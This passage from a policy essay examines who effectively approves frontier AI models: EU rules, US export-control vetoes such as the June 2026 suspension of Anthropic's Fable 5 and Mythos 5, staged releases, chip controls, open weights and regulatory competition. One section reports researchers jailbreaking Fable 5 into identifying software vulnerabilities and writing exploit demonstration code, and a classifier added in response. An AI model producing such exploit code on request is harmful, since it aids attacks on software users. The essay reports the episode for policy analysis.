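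Similar laws are also weak evidence of copying. Siegmann and Anderljung warn that it is hard to tell whether a government has followed Europe or has simply responded to the same need. Californian and European lawmakers may also both have drawn on frameworks that companies had already published. European rules may still have helped California's law indirectly, because a developer that has prepared a framework for the EU can satisfy California at little extra cost and so has less reason to fight the bill. Anthropic endorsed California's law, but it cited its own long-standing practices as the reason and did not mention European compliance.

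The federal government is unlikely to copy the AI Act, for legal as well as political reasons. Gmeiner argues that some of the Act's main obligations would face serious difficulties under the First Amendment if Congress enacted them, because American courts protect speech from government interference more strictly than European courts do. An American company that chooses to apply the same obligations to its American users doesn't raise this problem, since no American official has compelled it. European rules could therefore shape what Americans see even if Congress could not enact them in the same form.

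The best-documented copying of frontier AI rules is in the United States, where New York and Illinois followed California's model. Vogel described car emissions rules spreading the same way, and Siegmann and Anderljung expected that any European influence on federal law would most likely come through the states.

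## The view that the developer's home government decides

If the European Commission bars a model from the European market, the developer can still sell it in Japan and Brazil. But the developer's home government has legal power over the company itself, so it can order the company to stop serving customers worldwide. On this view, a refusal at home applies everywhere, even when another country has stricter written rules.

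Bradford's theory depends heavily on market size, while this view depends on enforcement. A developer can largely escape a foreign regulator by leaving its market. It can't do the same at home, where its managers and engineers live and where it usually keeps its model weights and much of its computing hardware.

The home government's power works only as a veto. Regulators in Europe and China can still object to the sale of a model that the United States has approved. The view is therefore much more plausible for refusals than for approvals. In June 2026 the United States vetoed two models that were already in use.

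### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both run on the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. The US government had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch.

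On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government to suspend access to Fable 5. The directive covered every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for any such access and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

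American citizens could lawfully have kept using both models. But the directive took effect immediately, and Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for every customer. Its other models stayed available. With a few months' notice, Anthropic might have verified its American customers and cut off only foreigners, so part of the worldwide effect came from the directive's speed.

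No foreign regulator could have cut off customers in every country like this. Under the directive, Anthropic's own foreign staff also lost access to the model.

### The government's concern and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. An administration official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed it could "jailbreak" Mythos, or bypass its safeguards. Officials had first tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its national security systems. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026), a senior official gives another explanation, saying that the company's handling of the problem damaged the government's trust.

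Anthropic gives a more detailed account, tracing the directive to a report by Amazon researchers who had prompted Fable 5 (not Mythos 5) to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could write the exploit demonstration. The company argued that a narrow jailbreak did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

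These tests are Anthropic's own, and the company had an interest in the result. The government at first gave Anthropic only verbal evidence, so outsiders can check little of either side's case. Whether the directive was justified hardly affected who prevailed, since Anthropic complied the same evening even though it called the directive a misunderstanding.

The government relaxed the controls in two steps. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* shows from the letter's text that the exemption also covered foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. A letter of 30 June, quoted in Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export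 Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models.

The export controls lasted 18 days, from 12 to 30 June, but Fable's users waited 19 days because Anthropic restored access on 1 July. Sources differ on which figure they give for the length of the suspension.

Fable 5 came back with a new classifier, which Anthropic had trained to screen requests automatically. It blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. Anthropic announced the classifier for Fable 5 as a whole, so a programmer in Brazil now gets a more restrictive product because of a concern in Washington. Bradford describes European rules spreading in a similar way, but a company facing those rules can leave the European market.

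Anthropic also committed to giving government officials earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks, supplying staff and computing for joint research, and working towards a voluntary standard for the industry. The veto on two finished models thus gave the government some influence over models Anthropic had yet to release.

### OpenAI's staged release of GPT-5.6

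On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly reopened access to Mythos 5, OpenAI announced three new models under the name GPT-5.6, the most capable of which was Sol. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) explains that, at the government's request, the company was starting with a limited preview for partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI said it did not want this kind of process to become the "long-term default", but accepted it because it thought this was the best route to a broad release within weeks.

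Press accounts consistently describe more government control over the list of partners than OpenAI's post does, though the post does not contradict them. The post says only that OpenAI shared the partners' participation with the government. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of about 20 companies, and Roytburg and Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that customers needed government clearance first. TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* cites a report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that approval would be case by case.

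The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then did more testing, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the company had a "green light", and OpenAI released all three models to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. A White House official rejected that description, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" (*Scoop*, 2026), that testing was voluntary, and that companies alone decided when to release their models.

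### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, who works on technology policy at the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest case for this view in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He argues that the administration's steps together amount to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government decides what standard a model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. Anthropic lost two products after resisting a request, and two weeks later OpenAI agreed to a request. Conner thinks the export controls are now an implicit threat behind every "voluntary" review.

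The administration answers that the executive order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing and that companies are free to decline. Lutnick made this harder to believe when he wrote, after lifting the controls, that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Enterprise AI World, *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). But Fable 5 was under a licence requirement at the time, so his words do not show that GPT-5.6 also needed approval.

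The timing also complicates Conner's account. Axios reported that OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month before the preview, so the briefings began before Anthropic's suspension. OpenAI had expected that it might have to stagger the release, but it hadn't expected severe restrictions. It may have accepted stricter terms because it feared a similar suspension, but that fear can't explain why it first went to the government.

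The GPT-5.6 launch still fits the definition of de facto approval, because OpenAI waited even though no law required it to. Altman said publicly that the company had planned an open launch and changed the plan because of the government's request. Conner accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. He objects mainly to secret standards and the lack of a clear way to challenge decisions in court, because a president could use such a power to favour a political ally or a friendly company.

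It is less clear that later releases went through the same review. In mid-July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the government was choosing which companies could use new frontier models first. The White House again denied giving approvals. The administration finished its review framework in August but didn't publish it, and in October *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as unknown. Anthropic's commitments suggest that it would submit its next major models, but a commitment to give access doesn't show that the company waited for an answer.

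CAISI could have clarified this, but it has stopped publishing its research. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the renamed centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Officials had recently asked its staff to report informally to a White House office. A government doesn't need much expertise to refuse a model, as the June letter showed, but a body this small would struggle to examine every major release thoroughly.

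### The legal basis of the veto

*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, examines the law behind the June directive. The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that a company now needs a licence for a particular kind of export. The department cited a regulation about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but the directive applied to foreign nationals from every country.

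The main dispute is whether answering a foreigner's question counts as an export. Under the regulations, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country, but only if the technology is "released". A customer who sends a prompt receives an answer and never sees the model's weights. The department had earlier treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory can collect huge numbers of answers and train its own model on them, which is known as distillation. According to the essay, this is probably not enough, because the rules do not treat finished software as released source code merely because someone might, with much work, reconstruct the code.

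The essay accepts that giving a foreigner access to the weights themselves probably is a release of technology. The American government's legal position is therefore weakest over customers, against whom it acted in June, and stronger over copies of the weights and the foreign staff who work on them. A similar letter about a model still in training could keep foreign researchers away from its weights. This would not ban the training run, but it could slow a developer that employs many such researchers.

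The government no longer has a standing rule for this purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last days of the Biden administration. The regulation placed an export control on the weights of certain advanced closed models, but the bureau never enforced it. A new rule removed the control in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Without a replacement, the bureau would have to act against one company at a time, as it did in June.

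### Chips as a power over training abroad

A veto over American developers does not stop a foreign company from training its own model. To prevent that, the United States relies on chip export controls. Most advanced processors are built with American technology, and American export law still applies to those chips after they leave the country.

Licences depend on who controls the buyer as well as on where the chips go. In guidance issued on 31 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) confirmed that suppliers need a licence to provide advanced chips to any company that has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China or another country under an American arms embargo. But a Chinese developer could still rent time on someone else's chips in a country such as Malaysia and train its model there.

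The November rule deals with renting. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip power, to companies from the restricted countries. Linked data centres count together. The rule also covers intermediaries that train models for these companies. Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026) notes that operators already serving these companies have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain licences.

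The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. That is very little for frontier training. If each chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate in practice, a run of 10^26 operations would take

10^26 ÷ (750 × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 3.3 × 10^8 seconds,

or more than ten years. Even a run at the European threshold of 10^25 would take just over a year. A Chinese developer that obeyed the rule could rent enough to run a model for customers or to experiment, but not enough to train a frontier model on a competitive schedule.

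The power has several limits. Officials license customers, not models, so they can't let a safe training run proceed while stopping a dangerous one. Most of the restrictions target China, Macau and 21 other countries under an American arms embargo, so Washington has no say over a French company's training run in France unless it extends the licence requirements there. The November rule extended them to chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies. If Washington did the same to close allies, American chipmakers would lose a good deal of business and those allies would have more reason to buy from someone else.

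There are also legal doubts about the bureau's authority over remote access. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that providing computing capacity was outside its regulations. The bureau had also supported a bill to grant it that authority, which suggests it once thought it needed one.

American policy has not been consistently strict either. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) opened some chip sales to China to case-by-case review. One condition capped a product's shipments to China and Macau at half the volume shipped to American customers. By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).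 None had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted shipments of its H200 chip to China. A government that wants both to sell chips and to withhold them has less control over foreign training than its regulations suggest.

Chip controls also have no effect on weights that already exist, though they may delay the next Chinese model.

### Chinese developers

For a Chinese model, the home government is China's, and the United States is only a foreign regulator with a large market. American lawmakers have acted accordingly with the CHINA FIREWALL Act, a bill introduced in October. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, it would keep Chinese open-weight models off US government devices and stop agencies from buying software that depends on them. The models would remain available in the rest of the US market and in other countries.

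The view therefore implies that each home government can veto its own developers' models, not that Washington decides for the whole world. The June episode is evidence only about American models. Beijing has comparable power over companies and servers in China, but its published approval procedure applies to public services in mainland China. It could probably stop a Chinese company from offering a hosted model abroad, though it could do very little about open weights that people had already downloaded.

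Foreign competition also limits what a home veto achieves. When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, its customers could turn to other developers' models, including Chinese ones. Kimi K2.7's success with the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report suggests that the suspension kept little of that capability from anyone. The result doesn't show much more than that, because the vulnerabilities were simple and Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting flaws. A refusal at home keeps a model's capabilities from the world for a while if the model is well ahead of its rivals, but it mostly moves customers to a competitor if close substitutes exist abroad.

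### Overseas subsidiaries

An American developer could not escape its government's control by putting a model in a foreign subsidiary. Under the regulations, a company incorporated abroad counts as a foreign person, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to give the two models to its own foreign subsidiary. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the directive also covered re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Weights already on a server in Ireland would have remained subject to the order, and the American parent would have been responsible for any breach.

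The chip rules treat Chinese groups similarly. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that a Chinese company's subsidiary needs a licence even in a country that the restrictions do not otherwise cover. Both sets of rules depend on ownership, so setting up a new subsidiary changes little unless the parent moves.

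The country that hosts a subsidiary gains some power, since it can inspect the servers and give orders to local staff. It could in principle seize a copy of the weights and keep a model running after Washington ordered its withdrawal. It would then need people able to run and secure the model, and it would have a serious dispute with the United States. For most countries, seizing the weights is too drastic a response to a suspension of a few weeks.

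### One episode under one administration

The June suspension is a single case that lasted less than three weeks and involved a company already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon. Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026). Members of Congress had already asked, in a letter of 18 June published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026), whether the Commerce Department had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the statute sets out for emerging technologies. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the directive on 23 June, a week before Lutnick lifted the controls.

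The administration has not dropped the threat. In October Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, argued that export controls could keep AI companies in line (Stan, 2026, *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line*). But Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and have promised to investigate AI companies and the administration's decisions on chip exports. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026) predicts more congressional oversight and advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments. Companies may become more reluctant to agree to informal requests like the one OpenAI accepted.

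A court or a new Congress could restrict the use of export law against a model's customers, but the home government would still have the advantage of having the company and its weights within its territory. Congress could also turn the informal practice into law. The American AI Security Act, introduced on 10 November by a Democrat and a Republican, would require developers to give the National Security Agency 30 days of access to certain models before release, with a possible extension of another 30. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deployment. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

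## The view that developers avoid strict regulators, so the most lenient decides

A home government's veto matters less if developers can choose where to be based. Some observers expect developers to move to the countries with the lightest rules, or at least to launch and publish their models there. Strict governments would then lose products and investment, and would relax their rules to win them back. Each relaxation would put pressure on other governments to do the same, which critics call a race to the bottom.

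Developers have made this argument to governments. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), a critique of such claims, reports OpenAI's warning that "regulatory arbitrage", or moving to wherever the rules are lightest, will drive AI development to countries with little oversight. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, reported that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had criticised American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". If officials believe such warnings, a company can benefit from them without relocating any of its work.

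### A model of two governments competing for AI investment

*To regulate or not* (2019) gives a formal reason why a developer would want looser rules. It models a race to be first with a powerful AI system. A developer that takes safety precautions incurs a cost c > 0 and moves at speed 1. A developer that ignores them avoids the cost and moves at speed s > 1, but runs a risk of disaster that, in the model, falls only on that developer. If s is 1.5, skipping precautions cuts an 18-month project to 12 months.

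The players in that race are developers. To see how governments might compete for them, suppose two countries each host AI investment worth 10 (all figures here are invented). Each government chooses strict or lenient rules. If their choices differ, half of the strict country's investment moves to the lenient one. Lenient rules also lead to accidents and misuse, which cost the lenient country 2 and its neighbour another 2.

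If both governments are strict, each country gets 10. If only one loosens its rules, it gains 5 in investment and loses 2 through harm at home, for a total of 13. The strict country loses 5 in investment and 2 through harm from abroad, for a total of 3. If both are lenient, no investment moves, and each country loses 2 through harm at home and 2 through harm from abroad, for a total of 6.

| A country's own rules | Other country strict | Other country lenient |
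|---|---|---|
| Strict | 10 | 3 |
| Lenient | 13 | 6 |

Each government does better with lenient rules, whatever the other does. Both therefore loosen their rules and end up with 6 each, instead of the 10 each would have had if both had stayed strict.

The result depends on how much investment moves. If m is the share that leaves a strict country, a government gains from loosening when

10 × m > 2,

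that is, when more than a fifth of the investment would move. If only a tenth would, a government that undercuts its neighbour gets 10 + 1 − 2 = 9, which is less than 10, and both stay strict. The harm to the neighbour does not appear in the condition, because the government that loosens its rules doesn't bear it. A country that expects most of the damage from a dangerous model to fall abroad therefore has more reason to be lenient.

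The game assumes that the countries are equal, that they choose once and at the same time, and that they can't make a binding agreement. It also assumes that a rule applies where the developer works, but the EU AI Act applies where the developer sells. The game therefore fits rules on training and on companies much better than rules on release.

Published models of AI regulation often leave out relocation. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) and *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?* (2025) both acknowledge this omission, and the earlier paper suggests treating regulatory blocs as competing islands. *Both eyes open* (2023) comes closer to modelling it, since its regulators and AI companies both learn which behaviour to imitate.

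However, looser rules are not always worse. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) summarises later work on the developers' race, in which punishing every unsafe developer reduced unsafe behaviour but, under some conditions, also held back beneficial innovation. Punishing only developers that had made a voluntary safety commitment largely avoided that problem. A government that loosens its rules may therefore be correcting a mistake rather than joining a race to the bottom.

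### Late launches in Europe

*Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), provides the best evidence on late launches. It examines 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, compared with 7% for the UK. Meta delayed or withheld the largest share of its releases, about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK.

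The longest that Europeans waited for a model that was then the world's best was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024, but European programmers could use the model through its programming interface from the same day as Americans. British users did not have to wait for the leading model at any point.

The researchers tentatively attribute 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases they found to regulation. (The 68 seem to count the EU and the UK separately, since 11% and 7% of 375 come to about 41 and 26.) Nine had other main causes, such as a shortage of computing power or missing language support. The main regulatory barrier was data protection law, especially as it applies to training on personal data. The EU and the UK have similar data protection laws, and GovAI thinks the EU saw more delays because it enforced its laws more aggressively and was slower to explain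 how they applied to language models.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed a release. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models applied for only ten months of the period GovAI studied, and the Commission could not enforce them until after that period ended. The count is therefore good evidence of how developers respond to privacy law, but very weak evidence of how they respond to an AI law backed by fines.

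Companies have cited other laws for delays to particular products. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) linked Apple's delays to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law, Meta's to the GDPR and OpenAI's to the AI Act. The OpenAI case doesn't necessarily contradict GovAI, because a company can cite a law that isn't the main cause, and many disputes concern features built on a model. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, are one such feature. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, they launched in the United States in May 2024 and were spreading to more than 100 countries while Europeans still saw ordinary links.

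Some of these delays may be lobbying. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of slowing launches to undermine the new rules. Bill Echikson of the Digital Innovation Initiative told Fortune (2025) that uncertainty about fines was the reason, but that companies might also be "making a political point about overregulation". GovAI relied on public sources, which make it hard to tell legal obstacles from excuses.

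A delay can put pressure on officials whatever its motive. *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says* (Markeviciute, 2026) reports that John Lidiard, one of the GovAI researchers, said policymakers should take late access into account when they design AI rules. That is sensible advice, but if policymakers follow it, withholding a product could lead to weaker rules.

The available surveys cover small firms. The App Association, a trade group that campaigns against early regulation, commissioned surveys of more than 1,000 technology companies in the EU, the UK and the United States. Nearly 60% of the European firms reported that regulation had delayed product development, against 44% of the American ones, according to *Europe's AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* (Jones, 2025). The gap of about 16 percentage points is modest, given that the American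 firms supposedly face few rules. The surveyed firms also mostly build on other companies' models.

GovAI's figures do not suggest that developers are moving away from Europe. Delays became less common over time, perhaps because companies built up their legal teams or regulators clarified the rules. In the first five months of 2026, none of the models that the four developers released to the general public came late to the EU or the UK.

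### Reduced versions

A developer can also stay in a strict market by offering a different product there, which is the "split" choice in the earlier worked example. The Centre for European Reform gives several examples from before the frontier-model rules. Meta offered paid subscriptions without targeted advertising on Facebook and Instagram only in Europe, to comply with the GDPR. After competition cases, Microsoft produced versions of Windows without its own media player or browser, and Google changed how it listed shopping sites, but both made these changes only in the EU.

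A rule on training data has a different effect. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that X agreed to stop using Europeans' public posts to train its Grok model after Ireland's Data Protection Commission took the company to court. Since one set of weights serves every market, users in other countries also get a model trained without those posts. Losing the posts probably changes the model only slightly, but a developer that wanted to confine the rule to Europe would have to train a second model.

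### Licences that exclude a territory

Developers of open-weight models can deny people in particular places permission to use them. In 2024 Meta announced that it would withhold its upcoming multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, from the EU because of "the unpredictable nature of the European regulatory environment". It still planned to release them in the UK, even though the UK has a similar privacy law, according to ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe*.

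Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* grants no rights in the multimodal models to individuals domiciled in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. End users of products that contain the models are exempt. The restriction was still in force in August 2026, when Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ* listed Llama 3.2, 3.3 and 4 as the models it covers.

According to the FAQ, the exclusion is narrow. An American company may build a product on Llama 4, even using programmers in its European office, and sell it to Europeans, but a company based in Paris may not build the same product. European consumers can therefore still get the technology, and the main losers are European developers, who must compete against licensed foreign firms.

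Meta chose different terms for its next open-weight family. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) reports that Meta released Muse Glimmer, a multimodal model with 30 billion parameters, under the Apache 2.0 licence on 10 August 2026. This standard open-source licence has no territorial exclusion. Muse Glimmer is small, but Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model* reports that Meta has also promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2.

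The Chinese company Tencent went further than Meta and then reversed itself. In September 2025 it released an image model, Hunyuan Image 3.0, under a licence that does not apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea (Tencent, 2025). On 23 April 2026 it released a language model, *Hy3 preview*, under another of its own licences. It released the finished Hy3 on 6 July under Apache 2.0, for developers worldwide (Tencent, 2026). The change removed the preview's geographical restrictions, according to VentureBeat's *Tencent's Apache-licensed Hy3 takes on GLM-5.2 at half the size*.

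Developers in the excluded places waited 74 days after the preview for a version they could lawfully use. In its announcement, Tencent presented the new licence as a way to make the model more accessible and did not mention regulation. On the discussion page for Hy3, a user in the EU thanked the company for "listening to the feedback". By August, Tencent was working with a South Korean partner, Cafe24, to offer Hy3 in that country.

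The timing of recent releases fits the lenient-jurisdiction view poorly. South Korea's AI law took effect in January 2026, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. Tencent opened Hy3 to both markets between or around those dates, and Meta released Muse Glimmer eight days after European enforcement began. If fear of AI law had been the main reason for the exclusions, they would probably have spread in 2026. The need to win developers from competing open models may have mattered more.

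### Moving the training run

The cases so far concern where a company offers a model, and none involved moving a training run to escape a safety rule. Some researchers consider such moves a serious risk. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which proposes using cloud companies to help enforce AI rules, warns that developers could relocate to countries with lower standards or send their computing work there. It recommends common international rules to prevent this.

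For now, a developer would gain little from moving, because there is no training licence to avoid and existing duties mostly apply wherever the product is sold. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), a study of ways around the AI Act, cites research that describes compute thresholds as easy to game. A developer that wants lighter duties might do better to train a model with just under 10^25 operations than to move it abroad.

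Hardware also limits the choice of country. At the rate assumed earlier for Nvidia's H100 chips, a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need

10^26 ÷ (8.64 × 10^6 seconds × 4 × 10^14) ≈ 29,000 chips.

If each chip draws about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of servers and cooling, the site needs about 40 megawatts for more than three months. It also needs enough capital to buy the chips and, under the November rule, perhaps an American export licence. A country without such a data centre can't attract the run with a lenient law alone. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for approving frontier models, says of enforcement that large runs are difficult to hide because only a few data centres can train these models.

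Training licences would change this calculation. If one country made developers wait six months for permission and another with enough chips and power did not, a developer might well train its next model in the second country, which would raise m in the two-government model. But as with overseas subsidiaries, the developer would also have to move its parent company to escape the home government fully.

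### Open weights need only one permissive country

The lenient-jurisdiction view is strongest for open weights. Once a developer publishes the weights in a country that allows it, people elsewhere download them within hours, and no authority can then recall the copies. A licence that excludes the EU deters companies with lawyers but does little to stop individuals or criminals.

The strict regulator keeps some control over larger models, because few people can run them at home. Tencent recommends eight data-centre chips with large memories to serve the Hy3 preview. Most users of such a model will go through a hosting company, which a government can order to remove it. A government can also stop banks or hospitals from using a particular model. These measures work less well for a model like Muse Glimmer, which Meta designed to run on a laptop, according to Nolan.

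Even a country with no rules matters only if a frontier developer is based there or someone there holds the weights. In practice, the decision belongs to the most permissive government among those with a capable developer willing to publish. For the strongest open models, that means mainly China and the United States. The lenient-jurisdiction view is then a version of the home-government view in which one home government's permission can override another's refusal. If the US government stopped an American company from publishing a model, a Chinese company could release something similar, and Europe would have little control over either outcome.

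Licensing terms still affect who can build a business on a model, as the Llama clause did. Availability is therefore a separate issue from lawful commercial use. A single lenient country can make a model available to everyone, but each market keeps considerable power over whether businesses there can lawfully use it.

### Whether the EU has yielded

The EU postponed part of the AI Act in 2026 through an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus. The original deadline was August 2026 for high-risk uses of AI, such as recruitment and credit scoring, where a mistake can seriously harm someone. The new deadline is December 2027 for standalone systems and August 2028 for AI inside regulated products, according to Report's *Mandatory requirements for high-risk AI systems in EU postponed* (2026).

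The Commission denied that it was retreating. Its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, said companies needed standards, specifications and guidelines before the duties applied, according to TRT World's *EU delays rollout of high-risk AI regulations until end of 2027*. The same article mentions lobbying by American and European technology companies and concerns raised by Washington. Mondaq's *Winter AI Wrap* describes the proposal as a response to growing business pressure and an effort to keep the EU competitive, particularly with the United States. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* notes that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister who wrote an influential report on European competitiveness, had called for the high-risk rules to be suspended.

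The official reason for the delay has some independent support. Andres Ojaver, a legal consultant in Estonia, told a conference in October that the standards were late and that member states were still setting up their supervisory authorities. Some of the changes also cut duplication. One certification body will be able to check a product against both the AI Act and the existing product rules, if enough qualified bodies exist (Verfassungsblog, 2026). But unfinished standards and fear of foreign competition were both reasons to delay, so we can't tell from the postponement which mattered more. Another extension after the standards are ready would be much stronger evidence of a race to the bottom.

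Critics care less about the motive for such delays than about their effect. In July, Henning (2026) reported another delay, this time to the EU's register of high-risk systems, in *EU's high-risk AI database pushed back to mid-to-late 2027*. Civil society groups warned that such delays weaken safeguards where the danger is greatest.

The Omnibus is weak evidence that the EU yields to competition for frontier developers, because the Commission's powers over frontier models still took effect in August as planned. If that competition had driven the Omnibus, the EU would surely have delayed those powers first. The relief went instead to a much larger group of companies that use AI in hiring, lending or manufacturing, many of them European firms with a voice in national politics.

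Regulatory arbitrage may be a more immediate problem inside the EU. Member states are setting up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test AI systems under official supervision. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that companies will choose the sandboxes they consider less strict. Frontier developers have less room to do this because the European Commission supervises general-purpose models for the whole EU.

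### Why developers have stayed in strict markets

Leaving Europe would be expensive. The Centre for European Reform put Europe's share of revenue at 22% for Meta and 24% for Apple, and the EU's share of the world's services imports at about 30%. It added that a manufacturer can send unsold goods to another country, but a digital company that leaves Europe loses the revenue, because it could already serve customers elsewhere. Companies that threatened to leave have therefore tended to back down. OpenAI, for example, announced in May 2023 that it had no plans to leave Europe.

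This argument is somewhat weaker for frontier AI. Answering each request uses scarce chips, so a developer short of capacity could use the chips that serve Europeans to serve Americans instead. GovAI found that compute shortages caused some delays. But while a shortage can be a reason to launch late in Europe, it is seldom a reason to give up such a large market permanently.

American policy is even harder to reconcile with a race to the bottom. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws, arguing that a patchwork of rules threatened American competitiveness. According to Mondaq, the order created a task force to challenge those laws in court and tied some federal funding to states' compliance with federal policy. The order is close to what the race-to-the-bottom model predicts. But six months later the same administration suspended two Anthropic models,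 and OpenAI phased a launch at the administration's request. Neither company moved abroad in response.

GovAI suggests that American national security concerns may now restrict Europeans' access to frontier AI more than regulation does. In September, Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026) reported on one example, the EU's three-month wait for a model from Anthropic, which had already signed the EU's Code of Practice.

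## The view that governments need a common approval procedure

Supporters of a common procedure object to one government making a decision whose consequences fall largely on people elsewhere. This happens when the strictest large market prevails, because other countries then live with the European Union's rules. It also happens when the home government prevails, because the US and Chinese governments then choose for everyone who uses their companies' models. Where a developer can publish weights from a lenient country, that country's permission is enough. Supporters want governments to agree on how to test a frontier model and, in the more ambitious plans, on when to refuse it.

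### Duplicated tests, gaps and decisions left to one state

Separate approvals waste effort because every market gets the same model weights. If eight authorities each test the model, the developer has to arrange access and answer questions eight times, and the eighth team will probably find little that the others missed. Good testers are also scarce. According to *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, no public or private institution has yet done frontier evaluation at scale.

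This duplication is still modest because few governments test models and OpenAI already uses one framework for both California and the EU. It would become serious if many countries required approval before launch, as China does.

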